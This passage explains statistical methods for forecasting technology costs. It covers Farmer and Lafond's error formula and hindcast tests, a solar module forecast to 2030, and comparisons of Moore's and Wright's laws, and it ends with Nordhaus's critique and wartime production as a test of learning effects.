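A forecaster could also use the carry-over to improve the forecast itself, by adding the part of this year's shock that should return next year. When Farmer and Lafond tried this, it reduced errors by only a few percent, even one year ahead. Autocorrelation affects the margin of error much more than it affects the forecast.

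### Solar modules from 2013 to 2030

Farmer and Lafond applied the formula to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. They used 33 yearly changes, giving μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15, and a θ of 0.63, which they had chosen to match the forecast errors for many technologies. For 2030 the horizon is 17 years, and the calculation is as follows:

- Expected change in log price: 17 × (−0.10) = −1.7
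- τ + τ²/m = 17 + 289/33 = 25.8
- A\* = −1.26 + 2.62 × 25.8 = 66.2
- Standard deviation = 0.15 × √(66.2/1.397) = 1.03

The median forecast for 2030 is $0.82 × exp(−1.7), or about $0.15 per watt. The 2030 price would be above the 2013 price only if the log price were more than 1.7 above its forecast, which is 1.65 standard deviations. Under a bell curve, the probability of this is 5%. Under a Student t distribution it would be about 5.5%, but with 33 yearly changes Farmer and Lafond considered the bell curve close enough.

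The same calculation works for any other price. The chance of a price below $0.30 is about 75%, and the 95% prediction interval runs from about $0.02 to $1.13, a factor of 57. Solar module prices fell fairly steadily over the long term, but they departed widely from the trend in the early 2000s, which raised the estimated volatility and widened the interval.

The chance of a price increase is sensitive to the assumptions about errors, even though the median forecast is the same in each row below.

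| Assumption | Standard deviation of log price in 2030 | Chance of a price above 2013's |
|---|---|---|
| Drift known exactly, no autocorrelation | 0.62 | 0.3% |
| Drift estimated, no autocorrelation | 0.76 | 1.3% |
| Drift estimated, θ = 0.23 | 0.90 | 3% |
| Drift estimated, θ = 0.63 | 1.03 | 5% |

Lafond and colleagues used θ = 0.23 in a later solar forecast, after averaging the estimates for individual technologies. From the first row to the last, the standard deviation grows by a factor of about 1.7, but the probability grows by a factor of about 17. The chance of an unlikely outcome is therefore much less certain than the width of the range. Still, every row implies that solar modules would very probably be cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

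### The chance that one technology undercuts another

The formula also gives the probability that one technology will be cheaper than another in a given year. Let y_S and y_C be the log costs of solar modules and a competitor, measured in comparable units. The forecaster needs the distribution of y_C − y_S, which is positive when solar is cheaper.

If the two costs are independent and the forecaster uses the same m and θ for both, the difference follows a bell curve with:

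mean = today's difference + τ(μ_C − μ_S)

variance = [A\*/(1 + θ²)] × (K_S² + K_C²)

The probability that solar is cheaper is the share of this bell curve above zero, or Φ(mean / standard deviation), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve.

Farmer and Lafond illustrated this with a hypothetical competitor that cost one third as much as solar in 2013 and had no drift. The difference in log cost in 2013 is −log 3, or −1.10. Solar's log cost falls by 0.10 a year, so the median forecasts cross after 11 years, in 2024. The next table shows the results of their formula for two illustrative values of the competitor's volatility.

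| Year | Chance that solar is cheaper if K_C = 0.05 | If K_C = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11% | 28% |
| 2024 | 50% | 50% |
| 2030 | 71% | 60% |
| 2033 | 77% | 64% |

The competitor's volatility doesn't change the projected crossing date, but it makes that date less certain. A volatile competitor may become expensive early on, so that solar overtakes it before 2024, or become much cheaper and stay ahead well after 2024. With K_C = 0.30, the probability that solar is cheaper levels off at about 89% even in the very long run, because the uncertainty about the two drifts grows as fast as solar's expected lead.

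These are the chances that solar is cheaper in the stated year. The chance that it has been cheaper at least once by then is higher, since the costs could cross and then cross back. The formula also treats random changes in the two costs as independent. If both technologies use the same materials, a rise in the price of those materials would increase both costs and largely cancel out of the comparison, so the formula would overstate the uncertainty about the difference.

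Farmer and Lafond used a hypothetical competitor because comparing solar with a real power source would also require forecasts of balance-of-system costs, for which they had no consistent historical data. The comparison would also have to account for sunshine, interest rates and, as solar's share of the supply grows, storage.

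## Testing the error formula on 53 technologies

A forecast can be inaccurate and still reliable if its errors are about as large as the forecaster predicted. In *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, Baumgärtner (2025) distinguishes comparing the accuracy of rival models, as Nagy and colleagues did, from checking whether a model's uncertainty estimates are correct. Farmer and Lafond mainly checked the uncertainty estimates of the random-walk model. They made thousands of forecasts from past dates and compared the errors with those the model predicts.

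### The sample

Farmer and Lafond took most of their cost records from the Performance Curve Database and added several others, including DNA sequencing. When two records covered the same technology, they kept only one, which left 66 technologies. They then dropped the 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount.

For this they divided each technology's average yearly change in log cost by its standard error, and kept the technology if a decline that strong would arise by chance less than 10% of the time. US corn, for example, got cheaper by about 2% a year over 34 years, but its volatility was 0.17. The standard error of its average yearly change is therefore 0.17/√33, or 0.03, which is larger than the change itself, so corn failed. Of the 13 technologies that failed, only crude oil and nuclear electricity got more expensive on average. The other eleven got cheaper,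 but too slowly or too erratically to pass.

These are six of the 66, with estimates by Farmer and Lafond from each full record:

| Technology | Years of data | Drift (μ) | Average yearly change in cost | Volatility (K) | In the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | −57% | 0.83 | Yes |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | −39% | 0.24 | Yes |
| Solar modules | 34 | −0.10 | −9.5% | 0.15 | Yes |
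| Primary aluminium | 40 | −0.02 | −2% | 0.08 | Yes |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −0.02 | −2% | 0.02 | Yes |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +0.13 | +14% | 0.22 | No |

Of the 53 technologies that remained, 39 are chemicals, many of them from the Boston Consulting Group's 1972 book. The other 14 are four kinds of electronic hardware, four energy technologies, three consumer goods, two foods and DNA sequencing.

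### Faster improvement comes with larger shocks

Technologies that improve quickly also tend to be volatile. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to the estimates for the 53 technologies:

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × (−μ)

The line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility, but this figure depends heavily on five technologies. The log costs of DNA sequencing, hard drives, transistors, DRAM and laser diodes fell by between 0.36 and 0.84 a year, while none of the others fell by more than 0.12. A fit on logarithmic scales, which gives these five less influence, still accounts for 73%. Some technologies are far from the line, which predicts a volatility of 0.40 for transistors (actual 0.24) and 0.10 for solar modules (actual 0.15).

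A forecaster can therefore be more certain that a fast-improving technology will get cheaper, but less certain how much cheaper. For example, a hypothetical technology on the line with a drift of −0.02 has a 94% chance of being cheaper in ten years, and its 95% prediction interval extends a factor of 1.3 either side of the median. One with a drift of −0.50 is almost certain to be cheaper, but its interval extends a factor of 17 either side. Both forecasts are based on 33 yearly changes and ignore autocorrelation.

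Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations. Part of the pattern comes from how they chose the sample. With 19 years of data, a technology passes their significance test only if its volatility is less than about 3.2 times its yearly improvement. This excludes technologies that improve slowly and erratically, such as corn, whose inclusion would have weakened the relationship. But the selection can't explain why so few fast-improving technologies have low volatility, since those would pass easily.

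### How the test worked

Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only the latest six years of costs, which give five yearly changes (m = 5). They used these changes to estimate the drift and volatility, then forecast the cost in every later year of the record. They acknowledged that a window of five is very small, but chose it because many of the records are short and a longer window would have left far fewer forecasts to test.

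The procedure produces 8,212 forecasts, but the number per technology varies widely. A record of T years yields (T − 6)(T − 5)/2 forecasts, so sorbitol, with eight years of data, supplies three, while milk supplies 2,701, a third of the total. Lafond and colleagues later noted that the milk series measures performance and isn't strictly a cost. Farmer and Lafond limited their main analysis to horizons of up to 20 years, which leaves 6,391 forecasts. Most of the excluded forecasts were for milk. They called the cut-off somewhat arbitrary, but including the longer horizons made little difference.

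| Horizon | Technologies with long enough records | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 53 | 684 |
| 20 years | 9 | 121 |

At each horizon, Farmer and Lafond averaged the squared errors, in units of the estimated variance, and compared the averages with the model's prediction.

Many of these forecasts overlap. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 and one made in 1991 for 2001 share nine of the ten future shocks that affect each, and four of the five yearly changes used to estimate each drift. Their errors are therefore correlated, and an ordinary significance test would greatly overstate the certainty of the results.

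Farmer and Lafond dealt with this by simulation. For each technology they generated an artificial cost history with the same length, drift and volatility as the real one, and a chosen autocorrelation θ. They ran the same forecasting test on these histories and repeated the process thousands of times with new random shocks. This shows how much the average error would vary by chance if the model were true, with the overlaps included. If the real average falls outside the range that contains 95% of the simulated averages, the model with that θ is probably wrong.

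The simulations also avoid a weakness in the formula for autocorrelated costs. When θ is positive, neighbouring yearly changes share part of a shock and tend to be alike, so an estimate from five consecutive changes usually understates the volatility. The formula doesn't account for this, and Farmer and Lafond found that it isn't very accurate for windows that short.

### How the errors grew

The observed errors grew with the horizon along a curve nearly parallel to the one the model predicts without autocorrelation. For m = 5, that predicted curve for the expected squared error is 2(τ + τ²/5), in units of the estimated variance. It rises from 2.4 at one year to 60 at ten years and 200 at twenty.

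Before the test, Farmer and Lafond had thought another pattern, long memory, quite plausible. In a process with long memory, a shock's influence on later changes fades so slowly that errors grow faster than in a random walk. They found no strong support for long memory.

But the actual squared errors were about twice those predicted by the simplest model, which has no autocorrelation. The gap was well outside the range that chance could explain, so a forecaster who used that model would have been too confident. For a technology with an estimated volatility of 0.05, doubling the squared error raises a typical ten-year error from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 1.7.

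One possible explanation is that extreme shocks are more common than they would be under a bell curve. Farmer and Lafond simulated random walks with such shocks and found that the shocks increased errors mainly at short horizons, but the real errors were also too large at long horizons. Positive autocorrelation fits better because it increases errors at medium and long horizons by a similar proportion.

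### Two estimates of autocorrelation

Farmer and Lafond estimated θ in two ways, and the results were far apart.

First, Farmer and Lafond measured it directly in each technology's full record. They left out eight technologies whose estimates were almost exactly 1 or −1, which usually means the estimation has failed. The remaining 45 estimates varied widely, with a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.35, and 35 of them were positive. When they weighted each technology by the number of forecasts it supplied, the mean was 0.25.

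They also looked for the value of θ that would make the model's errors as large as the real ones. For each candidate θ, they simulated the dataset 3,000 times, divided the real squared error at each horizon by the simulated average, and averaged these ratios over the 20 horizons. The average was closest to one at θ = 0.63.

With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors match the real ones well at horizons of three to twenty years. At one and two years, the real errors are somewhat larger than predicted, though still within the range expected by chance. With θ = 0.25, the predicted errors are too low at horizons of one to six years and barely acceptable beyond that.

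Farmer and Lafond then compared the distribution of rescaled errors with the Student t distribution that the model predicts. They measured the distance between the two in three ways, and counted how many of 10,000 simulated datasets were further from the predicted distribution than the real data were. With θ = 0.63, between 16% and 21% were further away, so the real errors were consistent with the model. With θ = 0.25, only 0.1% to 1.1% were, which is strong evidence against that value. The evidence against θ = 0 was even stronger.

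If a shock carried over in the simple way the model assumes, the two estimates should roughly agree. They might differ because short records give poor estimates of θ, and Farmer and Lafond doubted that averaging across technologies would fix this. But the value of 0.63 may also compensate for something the model leaves out, such as drifts that change over time.

Lafond and colleagues found evidence for this when they applied a similar method to Wright's law. Matching the distribution of errors suggested an autocorrelation of about 0.4, but the best value changed with the estimation window and the longest horizon they included. They took this as a sign that the model was wrong in some respect or that the process was changing over time. They instead used 0.19, the average of the direct estimates, and found the errors compatible with it. However, their forecasts used Wright's law and the true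 future output, so the result doesn't show that a low value would also work for Moore's law.

For most purposes, the choice between 0.25 and 0.63 makes only a modest difference. At long horizons and with long records, using 0.25 reduces the standard deviation of log cost by only about 12%. The choice matters much more when estimating the probability of an unlikely outcome, as the solar forecast for 2030 showed.

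### Longer windows and longer horizons

Farmer and Lafond also tested whether including older data reduces forecast errors. They compared windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes. The errors fell as the window grew, roughly as the model predicts for a constant drift.

Part of this improvement comes from the way they measured errors. They divided each error by estimated volatility, and a longer window improves that estimate, so the scaled errors would fall even if the forecasts were no better. Without autocorrelation, lengthening the window from 5 changes to 16 should reduce the squared error of a ten-year forecast by 69% on their scale and by a smaller but still substantial 46% in actual log cost.

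The longest of these windows gave the best results, but fewer than a third of the technologies have enough data to test longer ones. Farmer and Lafond extended the comparison to 35 changes and found similar results, though only five technologies remained at that length. These results are good evidence against discarding data after five or ten years, but weak evidence about whether costs from forty years ago still improve forecasts.

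Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias, but beyond that, actual costs were more often above the forecast than below it. Only 20 technologies have records long enough for a 12-year forecast, so a few that slowed down could account for the result. If the bias is real, though, long-range extrapolations of falling costs will usually be somewhat too optimistic. The formula doesn't allow for such a bias because it assumes that errors average zero.

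### Objections to the test

The six longest records (milk, magnesium, aluminium, transistors, DRAM and solar modules) supply more than half of the forecasts up to 20 years ahead, so the results could describe a handful of technologies rather than all 53. Farmer and Lafond checked this by recalculating the average errors for 10,000 random selections of 26 technologies. The errors still grew with the horizon in the same way, even though about half of the selections would have left out milk. Weighting every technology equally didn't change the results qualitatively either.

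These checks largely answer the objection for forecasts a few years ahead. They are less convincing at twenty years, where there are only nine technologies to choose from and 54 of the 121 forecasts are for milk.

Farmer and Lafond also chose the technologies with hindsight, which is a more serious problem. A forecaster in 1980 could not have known which costs would show a significant decline by the end of their records. This would do little harm if every drift were constant, because a forecast error depends on how later changes differ from earlier ones, and the average change over the whole record is almost unrelated to that difference.

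Selecting technologies with the significance test tends to remove some of the cases in which the method fails. If a cost fell for fifteen years and then rose for fifteen, forecasts made near the turning point would miss badly. But the technology would probably fail the test, because its average change in cost would be close to zero.

Farmer and Lafond reply that they were interested in technologies that are improving. They add that several of the 53 had breaks in their trends, and that the measured errors include the effects of these breaks. This partly answers the objection, but those technologies still improved significantly overall. The half-sample check can't resolve this, because every technology in every half had passed the same test. A fairer procedure would apply the significance test at each forecast date, using only the data available by then, and keep the technologies that later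 got worse.

The sample also has the database's bias towards technologies that survived and learning curves that researchers thought worth publishing. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset, which includes 51 of these 53 technologies, is likely to have a "strong sample bias". They knew of no database that covered all products in comparable units.

Random halves of the sample share this bias, so the half-sample check cannot detect it. The results are most relevant to established products with a record of getting cheaper, especially chemicals.

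The simulations may also overstate how much independent evidence there is, because they give each technology separate shocks. Real shocks can affect many products at once. Ethylene, for example, is a raw material for polyethylene, styrene and vinyl chloride, and all four are in the sample. A change in its price would affect the costs of the other three in the same years. Farmer and Lafond removed very similar technologies, but related products remain, so the true range of chance variation is probably wider than the simulated one.

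Another objection is that Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the errors and then tested it on the same errors, so the average size of the errors isn't independent support for the model. They point out that they adjusted only one number, using more than 6,000 forecasts, and that it had to fit 20 horizons at once. It was also possible that no value below one would be high enough to match the errors. This is a fair defence of the shape of the error curve, which changes little with θ, but a weaker defence of the value of θ itself. Choosing θ from half of the technologies and testing it on the other half would have been a better check, but their half-sample exercise only recalculated the observed errors.

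θ almost certainly varies between technologies, and Farmer and Lafond said they would be surprised if it didn't. They used one value for all of them because five annual changes are far too few to estimate θ for each technology, and a roughly right common value should forecast better than a very noisy individual one. The prediction intervals can therefore be right on average but too wide for some technologies and too narrow for others. They may be too wide for solar modules. The θ estimated from the modules' own record is only 0.05, and using that value instead of 0.63 would reduce the forecast chance that modules cost more in 2030 than in 2013 from 5% to about 1.6%.

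## Why time and cumulative output predict about equally well

In the comparison of six laws, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's, even though its forecasts used the actual future output. The main reason is that cumulative production usually grows at a fairly steady percentage rate, so it contains almost the same information as the date.

### Sahal's identity

Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Suppose that a technology's cost falls exponentially with drift μ, and that its cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r from a starting value x₀. Wright's law then follows in three lines:

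1. log cost = log p₀ + μt
2. log(cumulative production) = log x₀ + rt, so t = [log(cumulative production) − log x₀] / r
3. log cost = constant + (μ/r) · log(cumulative production)

The last line is Wright's law with the exponent ω = μ/r.

For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate ω = −0.380 and r = 0.318 from 41 years of data. Multiplying the two gives a drift of −0.121, the same drift they measured directly from prices. For transistors, the product is −0.494 and the measured drift is −0.498.

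The proof holds even if production has no effect on cost. Suppose university research lowers the log of a product's cost by 0.10 a year, while the log of its cumulative sales grows by 0.20 a year for unrelated reasons. Wright's law will fit perfectly, with an exponent of −0.5. Likewise, if production does drive costs down and grows at a steady rate, Moore's law will fit perfectly.

Nagy and colleagues checked the identity by estimating μ, r and ω separately for their 62 technologies, and found that ω clustered tightly around μ/r. This agreement follows mostly from arithmetic. If cumulative production grows almost exponentially, a regression of cost on production has to give an exponent of roughly μ/r, whatever makes the cost fall. The check is therefore good evidence that production tends to grow exponentially, but not that Wright's law is correct.

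The exponent can be meaningless when production grows slowly. For milk, Lafond and colleagues estimate ω = −2.59, which implies that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 83%. But they estimate that cumulative production grew only 0.7% a year, so a doubling would take about a century, longer than their 78-year record. The exponent is so large because they divided a small drift in cost by an even smaller growth rate.

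### Why cumulative production is so smooth

If annual output grows exponentially, cumulative output eventually grows at the same rate. Annual output fluctuates, but adding up many years of it removes most of the fluctuation.

For example, suppose an industry has made 1,000 units so far, and its log output grows by 0.1 a year. In a normal year it makes about 105 more units, which brings the total to 1,105. If output is 20% higher than normal, it makes 126 units and the total reaches 1,126, which is less than 2% higher than it would have been.

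Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this smoothing. They assumed that annual output follows a random walk with drift, so a good year raises output permanently. Let g be the average yearly growth of log output and σq the standard deviation of that growth. For small fluctuations, the formula follows from a simple argument:

- This year's growth in cumulative production is a weighted average of this year's and earlier years' growth in annual output. The latest year has a weight of 1 − exp(−g), and each earlier year's weight is smaller by a factor of exp(−g). With g = 0.1, the weights are 9.5%, 8.6%, 7.8% and so on.
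- The variance of such an average is σq² times the sum of the squared weights. That sum equals [1 − exp(−g)] / [1 + exp(−g)], which is the hyperbolic tangent of g/2.

If σx is the standard deviation of the yearly growth in log cumulative production, then:

σx² ≈ σq² · tanh(g/2)

With g = 0.1 and σq = 0.2, tanh(0.05) is about 0.05, so σx² is about 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002 and σx is about 0.045. In a typical year, log output might change by between −0.1 and 0.3, while log cumulative production grows by between about 0.055 and 0.145.

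The formula fits the data fairly well overall, though not for every technology. It gives 0.08 for solar modules, compared with a measured 0.13, and 0.054 for primary aluminium, compared with a measured 0.040.

Some of the smoothness may come from how Lafond and colleagues estimated what each industry had made before its records began. They needed an estimate because most records begin long after the first unit was made. They assumed that earlier output had grown at the record's average rate, which makes the starting total equal to the first recorded year's output divided by the growth rate. If recorded output is 100, 110 and 121 units, the estimated starting total is 1,000, and it then rises by exactly 10% a year, to 1,100, 1,210 and 1,331. If the industry had begun in the first recorded year, the total would instead be 100, 210 and 331, rising by 110% and then 58%.

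The correction seems reasonable for an old product, but it makes the two laws more alike. It also doesn't work for a product whose output isn't growing, because the growth rate is then zero. Lafond and colleagues had to drop electric ranges for this reason, even though the two laws should give clearly different forecasts when output is flat.

### The test on 51 technologies

Lafond and colleagues started with the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond had used to test Moore's law. They left out electric ranges. They also left out DNA sequencing, for which they had no production figures.

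They wrote Wright's law as a model of yearly changes. With y for log cost and x for log cumulative production, it is:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = ω[x(t) − x(t − 1)] + η(t)

Here η(t) is a random shock with standard deviation σ_η and a permanent effect on cost. For each forecast, they estimated ω from the latest five yearly changes, using a regression line through the origin. They then started from the latest cost and applied ω to the actual future growth in cumulative production.

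If the shocks are independent, the error at horizon τ has this variance:

σ_η² × [τ + (τ²/m) × r_f² / (r_p² + σx²)]

Log cumulative production grows by an average of r_p per year in the estimation window and r_f per year over the forecast period, and σx measures how much yearly growth varied within the window. If growth is the same every year, past and future, the final fraction equals one and the formula has the same form as the one for Moore's law.

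The next table applies the formula to a ten-year forecast with m = 5 and average past growth of 0.10.

| Variation in past growth (σx) | Average future growth | Standard deviation of the error, as a multiple of σ_η |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 5.5 |
| 0.045 | 0.10 | 5.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.7 |
| None | 0.05 | 3.9 |
| None | 0.20 | 9.5 |

Irregular growth in past production makes the forecast more accurate because the exponent is easier to estimate. Suppose log cumulative production grows by 0.4 over four years. If it grows by 0.1 every year, each year's cost reduction is small and a random shock can hide it. If it grows by 0.3 in one year, 0.1 in another and not at all in the other two, the year of fastest growth should bring a large cost reduction that is easier to distinguish from random shocks. The standard error of the exponent is then 37% smaller. However, the gain is slight with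 the modest variation in the earlier example (σx = 0.045).

The last row of the table matters to anyone planning to speed up a technology's deployment. If cumulative production grows twice as fast as before, any error in the exponent has twice the effect, so the cost forecast becomes much less certain.

All of this assumes that Wright's law is correct. If cost doesn't respond to production, irregular output only makes Wright's forecasts worse. The estimates from the full records include examples of both cases. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the yearly cost changes that each law leaves unexplained.

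| Technology | Variation in growth of cumulative production (σx) | Noise under Moore's law | Noise under Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium sponge | 0.20 | 0.099 | 0.075 |
| Solar modules | 0.13 | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Transistors | 0.12 | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| Hard drives | 0.13 | 0.314 | 0.364 |
| Laser diodes | 0.63 | 0.202 | 0.227 |
| Milk | 0.00 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

Wright's law removes about a quarter of the noise for titanium sponge (the raw form of the metal), but adds noise for hard drives and laser diodes. Across the dataset, Moore's law more often leaves less noise, though the difference is usually tiny.

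In the hindcasts, Lafond and colleagues divided both laws' errors by the same measure of each technology's volatility to compare them directly. The errors were strongly correlated, and Wright's law did only slightly better, even though it used the true future output. A forecaster who expects production to keep growing at its past rate could use Moore's law and lose very little accuracy.

### Alberth's result

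Wright's law did far better than a time trend in Alberth's 2008 study, so not every comparison has ended in a near tie. An earlier working paper, Alberth (2007), *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, describes how Alberth tested Wright's law but doesn't include the comparison with time.

Alberth tested forecasts on 12 technologies, including solar modules, gas turbines, Brazilian ethanol and Ford's Model T. He fitted a line to the first two data points of log price and log cumulative output, then forecast the price after one to six further doublings of output. He repeated this after adding each new data point. One doubling typically took two to six years. He had up to 130 forecasts at one doubling, but only four technologies had enough data for six.

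The choice of technologies may have favoured Wright's law. Alberth chose technologies whose production was still growing, to avoid cases where experience fades as production slows. Production of some also grew extremely fast. For example, cumulative output of Sony's laser diodes doubled 13 times between 1982 and 1994. Lafond and colleagues' figures show that growth in laser diodes was also very uneven.

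The starting value for cumulative output may matter too. Alberth mostly used the raw data, whereas Lafond and colleagues added an estimate of earlier production. When a total starts near zero, it grows quickly at first and then more slowly. If costs follow the same pattern, a time trend fitted to the early years will predict too steep a decline, while Wright's law will allow for the slowdown. This could explain much of the advantage of Wright's law if the 2008 comparison used similar data. The advantage would then also be real for young industries, where researchers can count early production.

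Alberth found little bias in the logarithmic errors, but the forecasts weren't precise enough for every purpose. Six forecasts of the cost of electricity from combined-cycle gas turbines, made two doublings ahead, ranged from 18% below the actual cost to 10% above it. The cost fell by only about 22% over the 16-year record, so a forecast of no change might have done about as well.

Forecasts of the production needed to reach a target price can be much worse. Suppose a technology costs ten times as much as its competitor. To match the competitor's cost, its cumulative production must grow about 1,300-fold if the learning rate is 20%, but about 3,100-fold if the rate is 18%. For Brazilian ethanol, Alberth compared forecasts of the total extra spending needed before it became as cheap as petrol. The forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of ten until about 70% of that money had been spent.

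### Improvement without exponential growth in experience

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Alberth's. They studied 28 fields of technology and compared performance with time and with the number of patents, their measure of effort. For integrated circuits they also had data on production and revenue.

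Performance improved roughly exponentially with time in all 28 fields, with an R² above 0.7 in each. The fits against patents were much weaker. An earlier version of the paper (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) reported a good fit in fewer than half of the fields. Where patents didn't grow exponentially, Sahal's identity gave poor estimates, even though performance followed Moore's law.

They concluded that Moore's law is more fundamental and that Wright's law is "a shadow of Moore's Law" when a technology improves through a series of new designs. They thought experience curves might be more relevant when one factory keeps making a single design. This distinction is plausible because workers can learn directly from repeating a task, while a new design may come from research elsewhere.

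But the evidence against Wright's law is indirect. It rests on patent counts, and a field can make far more of a product without patenting more. According to Lafond and colleagues, the study also counted patents annually rather than cumulatively. Annual figures fluctuate more, which puts them at the same disadvantage as annual output in Goddard's law. The study judged the laws mainly by how well they fitted past data rather than by how well they forecast. To reject Wright's law, researchers would need production data for many technologies whose output grew irregularly or stopped growing.

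### When growth slows

Moore's and Wright's laws give different forecasts once production stops growing at its old rate. Under Wright's law, with solar's exponent of −0.38, production growth of 0.318 a year means costs fall by about 11% a year. If growth fell to 0.10, costs would fall by less than 4% a year under Wright's law but still by about 11% under Moore's.

Forecasts based on time and forecasts based on cumulative output take a while to diverge. Suppose cumulative production of solar modules has been growing steadily at a rate of 0.318 a year, and then annual output levels off. Cumulative production still grows quickly at first.

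| Years after output stops growing | Cumulative production, as a multiple of its starting level | Cost under Wright's law | Cost under Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | $91 | $89 |
| 5 | 2.4 | $72 | $55 |
| 10 | 3.7 | $61 | $30 |
| 20 | 6.4 | $49 | $9 |

After ten years, one forecast is twice the other. But for a technology as volatile as solar modules, even a twofold gap would be poor evidence about which law is right. It is only about 1.1 standard deviations of the ten-year forecast error, given the volatility and autocorrelation that Lafond and colleagues used for solar. To tell the laws apart, researchers would need to study several technologies whose growth had slowed, or wait much longer.

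Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast the levelised cost of solar electricity, which is the lifetime cost of a power plant divided by the electricity it produces. Under Moore's law, which predicts cost from time, their median forecast for the global average in 2050 is about 8 USD/MWh. Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative output, would give the same figure if deployment kept growing at its current rate. That growth can't continue for long, because they estimate that solar and wind would then supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036.

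Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore also applied Wright's law to plausible decarbonisation scenarios by Way and colleagues, in which growth slows. The median cost in 2050 is then 12 to 15 USD/MWh, 1.5 to 1.9 times as high. They consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast. A rough calculation supports them. If the cost of solar electricity is as volatile as that of solar modules, one standard deviation in a forecast for 2050 is a factor of about three.

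"How predictable is technological progress?" uses Moore's law for its main forecast because it is simpler, and leaves open which method is best. But Moore's law has no term for deployment, so simplicity is a poor reason for planners to use it when deciding how much solar to build. Wright's law is more useful to them, but only if production causes costs to fall.

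## Does producing more cause costs to fall?

Governments often subsidise a young technology in the hope that more production will make it cheap enough to compete. This works if production itself lowers costs. If costs fall because of outside research or simply over time, the subsidy pays for more units but hardly changes what later units cost.

Solar modules show how much depends on the answer. The log of their cumulative production has grown by about 0.318 a year, and the fitted Wright exponent is −0.38. Suppose a module costs $100 today, and a subsidy would make cumulative production in ten years four times what it would otherwise be.

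| Share of the decline caused by production | Cost in ten years without the subsidy | Cost with the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| All | $30 | $18 |
| Half | $30 | $23 |
| None | $30 | $30 |

Because production has grown fairly steadily, all three assumptions fit the past about equally well. They also give the same forecast as long as that growth continues, and differ only if something such as a subsidy changes it. A government could therefore rely on a law that has forecast well for decades and still misjudge what a subsidy would achieve.

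### Nordhaus's argument

Nordhaus suggests that learning curves appeal to policymakers because they can justify early spending on technologies that can't yet compete. His objection is that a fitted learning rate usually includes progress that has nothing to do with production. In his model, costs fall because of both experience and outside progress, and demand grows partly because prices fall:

yearly fall in log cost = h + b·g

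yearly growth in log output = g = z + ε · (yearly fall in log cost)

Here h is outside progress, and b is the true effect of experience (Wright's exponent without the minus sign). The price elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The last term, z, is growth in demand for other reasons, such as rising population and income. Nordhaus assumes that prices follow costs and that output grows exponentially, so cumulative output also grows at the rate g. Solving the two equations gives:

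yearly fall in log cost = (h + bz) / (1 − εb)

g = (z + εh) / (1 − εb)

An analyst who fits a learning curve measures the ratio of these two rates:

fitted exponent = (h + bz) / (z + εh)

Subtracting b gives the error in the analyst's estimate:

fitted exponent − b = h(1 − εb) / (z + εh)

If there is any outside progress, the fitted exponent is too high whenever εb is less than 1. With b = 0.25, this holds for any elasticity ε below 4.

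In Nordhaus's numerical example, experience has no effect on cost (b = 0). Progress unrelated to experience lowers log cost by 0.01 a year, demand grows by 0.04 a year for other reasons, and the price elasticity of demand is 1. Output then grows by 0.05 a year, and the fitted exponent is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, a learning rate of 13%. This curve forecasts well, since cumulative output doubles every 14 years and cost does fall by 13% over that time. But if the government buys enough to double cumulative output in a single year, the curve predicts that a cost of $100 will fall to $87, when it will actually fall to $99, as it would have without the purchases.

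If the true exponent is 0.25 and everything else stays the same, the fitted exponent is 0.4. The analyst would report a learning rate of 24% instead of 16%.

The formula also shows that outside progress creates the error even if demand doesn't respond to price, and that a response only changes the error's size. With an elasticity of zero, the fitted exponent in the no-learning example would be 0.25, even further from the true value. But a response to price can entirely reverse cause and effect. In the earlier example of a product that gets cheaper through university research, sales might grow only because the price is falling. The fall in cost would then cause all of the growth in production without production lowering the cost at all, yet the learning curve would still fit perfectly.

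Adding a time trend to the regression rarely separates the effect of cumulative output from that of time when output has grown steadily. Using data on productivity in US business from 1948 to 2007, Nordhaus estimated an exponent of 0.28 without a time trend and 2.15 with one. The higher figure would mean that each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by 77%. Across 34 industries, his estimates with and without a time trend had a correlation of only 0.009. These results show how unstable the estimates can be, but they are weak evidence about any single technology because whole industries make many products.

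### War production as a natural experiment

A better test needs output that rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studies such a case in US military production during the Second World War.

The US Army grew from 189,839 soldiers in September 1939 to more than 1.4 million by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. A review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". In 1940, price was one of twelve criteria officials used to place contracts. By March 1942 they had dropped price and used only three criteria: fast delivery, saving the best facilities for the most difficult products, and choosing firms that needed little extra machinery.

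Cost may still have influenced orders somewhat. If two planes could do the same job, the military may have ordered more of the cheaper one, and an efficient firm could hope for further contracts. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer argue that these effects were small, because the military needed many kinds of equipment at once and most manufacturers were already working near full capacity.

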